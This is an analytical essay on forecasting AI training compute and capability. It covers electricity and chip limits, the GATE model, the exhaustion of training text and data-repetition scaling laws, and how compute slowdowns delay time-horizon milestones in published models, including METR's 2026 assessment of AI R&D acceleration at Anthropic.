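Estimates of how much power data centres will have in 2030 have risen since 2024. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that they will use 9–17% of American electricity, up from 4–5%, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. It puts their average load at 45–94 GW, compared with 21–22 GW in 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 report put average load at about 20 GW on 40 GW of capacity, so its central projection of 90 GW of capacity in 2030 corresponds to an average load of about 45 GW, which matches EPRI's low scenario.

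EPRI builds these scenarios by counting projects. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario assumes that most data centres now under construction will be running by 2030, along with 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all those under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning, which brings data centres' share of electricity to 13%. This takes some account of lead times, since a site that has yet to enter planning is unlikely to open by 2030. But the completion rates are judgements about a single date, 2030, and don't change with demand for AI. EPRI also warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

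Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates electricity use from planned shipments of computing hardware instead of from sites. It projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 (range 9.5 to 15.3%). The agreement with EPRI is reassuring, but neither estimate takes the lower of chip supply and site supply. If there are enough chips to use 15% of the country's electricity but only enough completed sites to use 9%, data centres will use 9%.

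Recent growth is consistent with the higher projections. S&P Global (2026) reports that grid power supplied to American data centres rose by 25% in 2025, to 64.4 GW, above the 58 GW its analysts had forecast. This total includes cryptocurrency mining, so it isn't comparable with Epoch AI's, but the growth rate is well above the 15% in Epoch AI's central estimate. If 25% growth continued to 2030, the 2024 method would give about 24 GW for the largest training run.

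The chip assumptions have held up better. Epoch AI had expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year and each chip to get 44% faster a year, which would raise yearly production of computing power 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. It now finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, so a forecast that extended that rate would have been far too high.

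Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, projects that global AI compute will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The forecast then checks the total against a ceiling set by the supply of these machines. About 700 could exist by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI, they could produce, between 2026 and 2031, chips drawing 390 to 430 GW.

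This forecast combines the two methods. It sets the slowdown by judgement, as a shock model does, and uses the machines only to check that the total is possible. If demand turned out much weaker, the path would not change until somebody revised it by hand.

### Paying more to grow faster

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) replaces a fixed supply with a rising price. In the model, spending on AI buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner who can foresee the results chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The model therefore calculates demand for compute, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 report took it from a trend.

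Building quickly costs more in *GATE*. The total cost of adding compute is:

cost = Q / (χ·a·H) × [(a·I·H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute, I is what the new hardware would cost at normal prices, and H is the amount of compute a dollar buys. The number a sets the size of the penalty, and χ sets how steeply it rises. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, citing the time it takes to build chip factories and the specialised equipment they need.

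With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the cost per chip compared with its normal price is:

| New compute in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times normal |
| 100% | 2.3 times normal |
| 200% | 4.3 times normal |
| 400% | 10.3 times normal |

The penalty depends on the stock's percentage growth rate, so doubling a small stock in a year raises the price per chip by the same factor as doubling a large one. In Edelman and Ho's model, by contrast, a large stock takes longer to double because doubling it requires new power plants and chip factories.

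*GATE* also has true ceilings, but they are very far away. As chips and algorithms approach their greatest possible efficiency, they improve more slowly. If chips could at most become 10,000 times as efficient, their rate of improvement would halve once they were 100 times as efficient, since that is half the distance on a logarithmic scale. A separate limit represents the heat that computers give off:

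usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / L)

The heat limit L is 2×10³⁸ FLOP a year, which assumes that computers use 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could do roughly 6×10²⁹ FLOP a year. L is about 300 million times as high, so it has no noticeable effect on a forecast for 2030.

The rising price does little to limit investment in the model. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025, according to *GATE*, would have been $25 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that actual spending on AI chips and data centres was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The model's planner spends so much because automating all work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, which justifies paying many times the normal price to automate it sooner.

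Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on *GATE*, call its default results far too aggressive and consider its prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried adding uncertainty for investors and letting AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. With both changes, investment in the first year fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. They could not identify the main cause of the gap. They also worried that adding bottlenecks until the results looked reasonable would mean forcing the model to produce the results they wanted.

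Epoch AI says in its documentation that *GATE*'s results are not the institute's forecasts, and recommends using the model to study general patterns because its numbers are much less reliable. Edelman and Ho, who call the $25 trillion result dubious, point out that *GATE* does not model lead times very explicitly. The model's planner can always get more chips in the same year by paying more, but in reality no amount of spending could have opened a new chip factory in 2025 unless construction had already begun. The *GATE* paper lists electricity and advanced chip manufacturing among the limits that its cost equation does not fully capture, and says that adding them explicitly could substantially change when and how far AI spreads.

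## What changes when the scarce resource is training data?

More investment does little to enlarge the stock of human text. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calculates that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That output is the same order of magnitude as the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

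A shortage of text won't end through new supply, as a shortage of power can, but developers can ease it by reusing the text they have.

### How the date moved

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, compared the growth of language datasets with the stock of available text. They expected developers to use up high-quality text around 2024 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. But when members of the team estimated the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, their average was about 20%.

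In June 2024 the group moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, attribute the change mainly to two findings by other researchers. The 2022 forecast had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, the same figure as in the *International AI Safety Report*. It assumed that about half of this text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that models could learn better from carefully filtered web pages than from curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others found that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

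Those factors raise 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, and none of that increase comes from people writing more. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The new estimate starts from Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. (Their median is 510 trillion because they simulate the uncertainty in each number.) They judge 10 to 40% of web text good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and estimate that repeating it increases the effective amount of data at most fivefold. Keeping 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and using them three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion. That figure already includes the gain from repetition, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't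 add the gain again.

The date also depends on how developers use the text. They often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. With fivefold overtraining the stock runs out in 2027, and with hundredfold overtraining it would have run out in 2025. Meta overtrained its Llama 3 70B model tenfold. Using private messages and closed social media would postpone the date by only about a year and a half, even if developers could overcome the legal and privacy problems.

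Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still puts the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It finds that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, and could on current trends before 2030. Frontier datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth at that rate would bring datasets to 300 trillion in 2027.

### Twice the data, four times the compute

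Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), so C = 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3·D²

| Training data (trillion tokens) | Largest run (FLOP) |
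|---|---|
| 100 | 3×10²⁷ |
| 300 | 2.7×10²⁸ |
| 400 | 4.8×10²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 3×10²⁹ |
| 20,000 | 1.2×10³² |

Doubling the data quadruples the ceiling, because a developer can then afford to double the size of the model as well.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, whose power and chip limits the previous section described, can serve as a check on the formula. It puts the data available in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, and the largest training run at 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP. For the same amounts of data, the formula gives 20 to 40% less compute. Rounding explains part of the gap, and a ratio of 12 to 16 tokens per parameter would explain all of it.

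Squaring also magnifies uncertainty. A 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute, which helps explain why Epoch AI found data the most uncertain of its limits. The top of the range requires every step to turn out favourably. In Epoch AI's illustration, the web holds 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, that stock doubles by 2030, a fifth of it passes the quality filter, and developers train on that fifth ten times.

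The compute ceiling set by training data rises slowly. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth of 0 to 10% a year in the stock of web text, which raises the ceiling by at most 21% a year. That rate may fall, since *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach the limit set by 400 trillion tokens of text in spring 2028. About a year later it would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI thought power and chips would allow by 2030, which needs about 800 trillion tokens. With text alone, data would therefore limit training before power did. Epoch AI expected power to be the earlier limit because it also counted images, audio and video as data.

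Those other kinds of data are hard to convert into tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI counted 22 tokens for an image or a second of video, and thought such data might triple the total, which would raise the compute ceiling ninefold. A year later it thought the increase might be tenfold or more, which would raise the ceiling at least 100-fold. Villalobos and colleagues estimated larger stocks of images and video than Epoch AI's 2024 forecast did, but concluded they were too small to prevent a bottleneck. All of these figures depend on the assumption that a language model learns about as much from a token of video as from a token of text, and there has been little research on whether it does.

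### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses value when a developer repeats it in training. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and number of passes, and in others they fixed the compute and replaced fresh text with repeats. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss (average error in predicting unseen text) only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

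They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose value. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 of their runs and got R* = 15.387756, which gives these values:

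| Passes | Fresh passes of equal value | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

The ten passes in Epoch AI's most generous case are worth 7.8 fresh ones by this formula.

The same law also discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique text would normally justify. They lose value faster than repeated text does, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. The table below applies both discounts to a developer who runs out of fresh text but keeps increasing compute fivefold a year, dividing the extra compute equally between a larger model and more passes over the text. One unit of compute is the largest run that the text supports in a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. "Value" is the compute that would give the same loss if fresh text were unlimited.

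| Years after fresh text runs out | Compute used | Passes | Value with a hard cap | Value with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 125 | 11 | 1 | 46 |
| 4 | 625 | 25 | 1 | 78 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 56 | 1 | 93 |

A hard cap on data stops progress from scaling at once, whereas repeating data lets the value of compute keep growing for several years. That value grows 4.6-fold in the first year, then 3.7-fold, 2.7-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold, and levels off at about 95 times its year-0 level. If the web holds 100 trillion usable tokens, year 0 falls around August 2026 on the fivefold trend. Growth in value would then not drop to half its normal rate until about 2029.

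These figures come from extrapolating the law far beyond the experiments, which used less than 200 billion unique tokens, about 500 times less than 100 trillion. The formula accounted for 78% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to. Muennighoff and colleagues also left out runs in which extra passes or parameters had clearly made the model worse, because the formula can't represent that effect.

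### When extra training does harm

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied that harm directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. A model with 300 million parameters improved with more passes over the text for a while, then got worse because it was fitting the details of the text too closely. Increasing model size also eventually stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

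Developers can prevent much of this with a setting called weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, a model with 300 million parameters is 0.17 above the limit of 3.43, and one with 1.4 billion is 0.04 above it. Better settings therefore removed the upturn, but larger models still approach a limit.

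Kim and colleagues lowered the limit further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard method, even with infinite compute, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques. If that held for frontier models, the compute ceiling would rise about 27-fold under the square rule. They expect the gain to persist with larger datasets, but they measured it with 200 million tokens, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many.

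Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, give repetition much less credit than Muennighoff and colleagues do. They compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, but the average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after roughly this many passes:

passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

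Here D, the number of training tokens, includes repeated tokens. The measured figure was four to five passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives about 25 passes. Code tolerated less repetition than prose.

About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check, all of which repeated their training text, ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curve had its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Training that model takes about 35 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would reach that level a little over two years after running out of fresh text. Within the range they tested, any further compute made the model worse. A developer would stop there, so a forecast should show the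 value of compute levelling off at that point, not falling.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from training methods. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from repeating data as a penalty added to the loss, and finds that strong weight decay reduces that penalty by about 70%.

In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2023 formula and fitted it to 500 runs of their own. For ordinary models they got R* = 4.4, so endless repetition would be worth 5.4 passes over fresh data, compared with 16.4 under the original constant. By the square rule, that is a ninefold difference in compute. R* rose to 6.9 when they kept half of each model's connections switched off and changed which half during training.

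Developers may also start repeating data before they run out of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) gives a scaling law in which the cheapest way to train shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes as data gets more expensive. Licensing fees could therefore have some of the same effects as a shortage.

### Data that models generate

Developers can also use models to write training data. This works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a model can write thousands of programs, and the developer can run tests on them and keep only those that pass.

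Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how much compute it might take to generate training data with an existing model. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. If the current model uses ten times as much compute on each answer, by working step by step, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer can then train the new model on those answers. Generating them takes about as much compute as the training itself, so the total doubles. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this doubling delays progress once, by ln 2 / ln 5 years, or about five months.

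Epoch AI called this calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its main estimate. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose variety, although mixing in human text helps. If the checks on generated data are imperfect, generating more eventually stops improving quality. A more modest method is to rewrite existing documents in new forms. Hao and colleagues (2026) compared this with plain repetition in *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation*, using models of up to 13 billion parameters, and report that it eases the limits of repetition.

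In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method needs very little human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for this stage of training its R1 model, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from it. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of data will not stop compute from growing before 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video prove worthwhile.

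In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. He cited an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had few attempts, but the original models solved more problems once the number of attempts passed a threshold, which ranged from 8 to 400 depending on the test. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If so, the original training text still limits what a model can do.

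Nesov was writing about the first generation of reasoning models and noted that more compute might change the result. METR's report of rapidly improving capabilities in November 2026 makes a nearby ceiling of this kind less likely, although it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of larger models and better data.

### Do sparse models run out sooner?

Nesov also argues that 20 tokens per parameter is far too low for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small fraction of their parameters (the active parameters). Such a model takes less compute to train to a given standard, but it needs more text for each active parameter. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 in which a model with one-eighth of its parameters active trained best on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one with one thirty-second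 active on about six times as many. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter best for the largest Llama 3 model, and multiplying that by six gives about 240 tokens per active parameter for the model with one thirty-second active.

If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the ceiling becomes:

C = 6·D² / r

Raising r from 20 to 240 lowers the ceiling to a twelfth of its earlier level, and compute growing fivefold a year would reach it about a year and a half sooner. A run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens instead of about 115 trillion. The largest datasets he knew of had 36 and 40 trillion tokens, so five passes over the larger one would supply only half of what the run needed. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which he expected in 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion tokens. He thought 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens might supply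 this, though probably not well. Under the 2023 formula, those 14 passes are equivalent to 980 trillion fresh tokens.

One commenter on the article suspected that the problem was even worse for datasets larger than those Muennighoff and colleagues had tested, which had less than a trillion tokens. The commenter argued that a dataset of 40 trillion tokens already explains the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it might help less. One reply pointed out that ordinary scaling laws already include the falling value of extra text. Another suggested that huge datasets keep helping because they contain more examples of rare things.

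Chai and Xiong's experiments give some evidence against the commenter's theory. When they increased unique web text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over the data stayed close to four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. But their largest dataset in that test had only 3 billion tokens.

Developers can also repeat some data more than the rest. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia worked better than training once on all of it.

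The ratio of 240 is best only when text is plentiful. A developer who is short of text can keep more of the model active. With one-eighth active, Nesov's run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP needs 280 trillion tokens. The developer can also make the model larger without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate could be worth up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. Sparse models also get more out of each unit of compute, so one that runs out of text at a twelfth of the compute is not necessarily a twelfth as good. Nesov's argument is a good reason to expect developers to start repeating text earlier, but a weaker one to expect progress to stop earlier.

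### Which model suits text?

A saturating curve suits human text best, because each way of stretching the supply works well at first and then less and less. A hard cap marks roughly where the slowdown begins, but in the repetition table it would have underestimated the value of compute by a factor of 4.6 after one year and 17 after two. A temporary shock would overestimate that value, because it assumes that growth soon returns to normal. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year, which gives no reason to expect that.

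Synthetic data could give a forecaster reason to replace the saturating curve with a permanent step down. If it doubles the compute needed for training and otherwise works as well as fresh text, compute is worth half its usual amount. That would be 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 units in the first three years after fresh text runs out, compared with 4.6, 17 and 46 from repeating text. A developer would therefore repeat text for the first two years and switch to synthetic data by the third. Growth would then be fivefold a year again, from a level 50% lower than fresh text would have allowed. This is most plausible for programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. For writing, history or medicine, a forecaster has more reason to keep the saturating curve.

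A shortage of text lowers the return on compute without reducing the amount available, so a forecaster should apply the curve to effective compute and let training compute follow its own trend. Capping training compute at 0.3·D² would wrongly predict that developers stop needing more chips and power as soon as fresh text runs out. Demand for both might eventually weaken, but only if developers or their investors decided to spend less because the gains were smaller.

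## How much do shortages delay forecasts of AI capability?

To turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of capability, a forecaster has to decide how much progress depends on compute. Published models make different assumptions about this and about the slowdown in compute. Their estimated delays range from about a year to seven years.

### If compute growth halves

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive a simple rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*: if growth in compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon. (They measure growth on a logarithmic scale, where half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.) The rule comes from two equations:

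Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

As before, Y is the time horizon, A the level of algorithms and C training compute. E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas. F can be any smooth function, and β and λ are positive constants. In the equation for dA/dt, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

The rule follows in four steps:

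1. Dividing the equation for dA/dt by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, within a period of months.
2. The growth rate of Y is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms unchanged.
3. If training and experimental compute grow in step, the growth rate of Y is γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute, meaning the two added together.
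4. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate remains proportional to that of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier in step 3 is about 0.89. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With that multiplier, this growth requires research compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year.

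A lasting shortage delays AI capability more in this model than in a forecast that holds algorithmic progress fixed. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. The model also leaves out researchers, both human and AI, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute.

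### A test on two model families

A forecaster can check whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from their scores on other benchmarks.

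If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales is a straight line with the same slope for both families. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one shared slope to 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the largest model had the least text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the figure to 94.9%.

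They don't consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. It also tests only half the model. Comparing two models with identical algorithms can't show whether better algorithms come from experiments, staff or something else, and the halving rule depends on the answer.

### OpenAI's spending plans

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly.

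| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month time horizon, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month time horizon, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028, when progress is slower. For example, an AI system's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month and spends more years in the slow period.

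Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. The slowdown is a ramp shock, because OpenAI's projections determine when it begins and how severe it is. The model doesn't include chip factories, power stations or revenue. If better AI systems brought in more money and OpenAI spent it on chips, the forecast would stay the same until somebody entered a new compute path. But the method accepts any compute path, and Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool for entering one. A forecaster could use the tool to convert a constraint model's output into time horizons.

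### An 18-month loss

Suppose a shortage halves growth in compute for three years, and the time horizon's growth rate halves as a result. If the time horizon normally doubles every seven months, it would double 2.6 times in those three years instead of 5.1. The shortage would therefore delay progress by 18 months. A time horizon that started at one hour would reach 6 hours instead of 35.

The shortage delays the forecast by 18 months whatever the doubling time. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the shortage would remove 4.5 doublings, which take 18 months at the normal rate.

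If compute then resumes its normal growth from the lower level, every later milestone arrives 18 months late, but most of that delay disappears if compute catches up with its unconstrained trend. Catching up would take a lot of construction, because after three years at half the normal growth rate, compute is at about 13% of its trend. Returning to trend within one year would require 29-fold growth, and doing so within three years would require 7.5-fold growth every year.

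Capability also recovers a little later than compute, because developers have missed three years of experiments. With λ set to 1 for illustration and the other estimates unchanged, the time horizon would still be about 9% below trend one year after compute fully recovers, and 2% below after two years. Most of the gap closes quickly because compute grows so fast that recent experiments far outnumber older ones.

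### How firm is the halving rule?

Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if algorithmic progress also depends on the number of researchers. They used estimates for OpenAI in which labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute and the company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small partly because training compute still counts in full and partly because staff numbers were already growing slowly.

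A developer short of compute could also prioritize training over experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments use the rest. If growth in total compute halved, OpenAI could keep training compute growing at its old rate by slowing the growth of experiments. By the model's equations, growth in the time horizon would initially fall by about 27%. OpenAI could do this for about three years, until training took up all its research compute.

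Diminishing returns would make the delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit to the two model families improved slightly, to 97.2%, and the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. They therefore call their main results a lower bound if returns diminish at all. But because the two versions fit almost equally well and forecast very different delays, data from two model families aren't enough to determine how long the delay would be.

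Progress in 2024 and 2025 suggests that AI capability depends less on compute than the halving rule implies. *METR Time Horizons* points out that time horizons started doubling about every 3.5 months without any faster growth in compute, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning. After two years at that rate, the time horizon would be about ten times as long as with a seven-month doubling time. Under the halving rule, this would have required much faster growth in compute. The article's best guess was that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. That would be consistent with a one-off gain from a new training method, which could leave the halving rule intact in later years.

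### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, takes research labour much more seriously. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its model in three stages:

- AI automates coding. The stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff.
- AI gets better at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
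- AI improves itself. In some simulations it goes from replacing human researchers to far surpassing people at almost everything within months, and in others progress fizzles out until more compute arrives.

The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then simulates how quickly a developer would reach that amount. In the simulation, better AI speeds up coding and research, which improves algorithms and so increases effective compute. The modellers have data for only some of the parameters and guess the rest, so they run many simulations with different values.

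The model takes compute and human labour as fixed series, with their future paths entered in advance. The modellers expect that growth in these inputs may slow because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy, and they put the slowdown into the series by hand. A simulation therefore gets no extra chips in 2028 if AI becomes very valuable in 2027, and loses no investment if progress is slow. The model combines the two methods, since it calculates the acceleration from AI research internally but treats any shortage of compute as a shock.

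Projecting slower growth in compute and labour delayed the forecast date for the automated coder by about a year. This explains a modest part of the change from the project's earlier model, which had put the milestone three to five years sooner, mainly because it included more help from AI before coding was fully automated.

A year is also much less than the four- and seven-year delays under OpenAI's spending plans, although the compute paths and milestones differ. Much of the disagreement is about what AI labour can do. In the AI Futures Model, AI that is already good at research can make up for some of the missing compute. Each doubling of the time horizon can also take less effective compute than the last, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues' check for diminishing returns assumes the opposite.

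The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and it has no separate limit on training data. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thought modelling data separately would delay the milestones "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. He moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for this and for unknown mistakes in the model. He did not say how much of the shift was for data, so nobody can test that part or replace it with a better estimate.

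The project's forecasts then shortened over 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. It also revised its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons to between 4 and 4.5 months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found new ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need. They had become uneasy about time horizons because it is unclear how long a time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus one is doubling and extend that trend to the level of an automated coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one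 is 0.5. Two doublings bring it to 2, which means engineers work three times as fast as they would without AI. They also added a method based on revenue. The forecasts shortened only slightly in August but changed a great deal three months later.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of whether progress depends on compute alone. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

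The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

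Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos and improvement at the old rate otherwise. The unreleased models make it much harder to defend a one-time jump over a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

Under the halving rule, progress can become twice as fast only if growth in research compute doubles, which on the figures above means rising from about 3.8-fold a year to about 15-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, which is well short of that even allowing for cheaper chips. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in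 late 2025.

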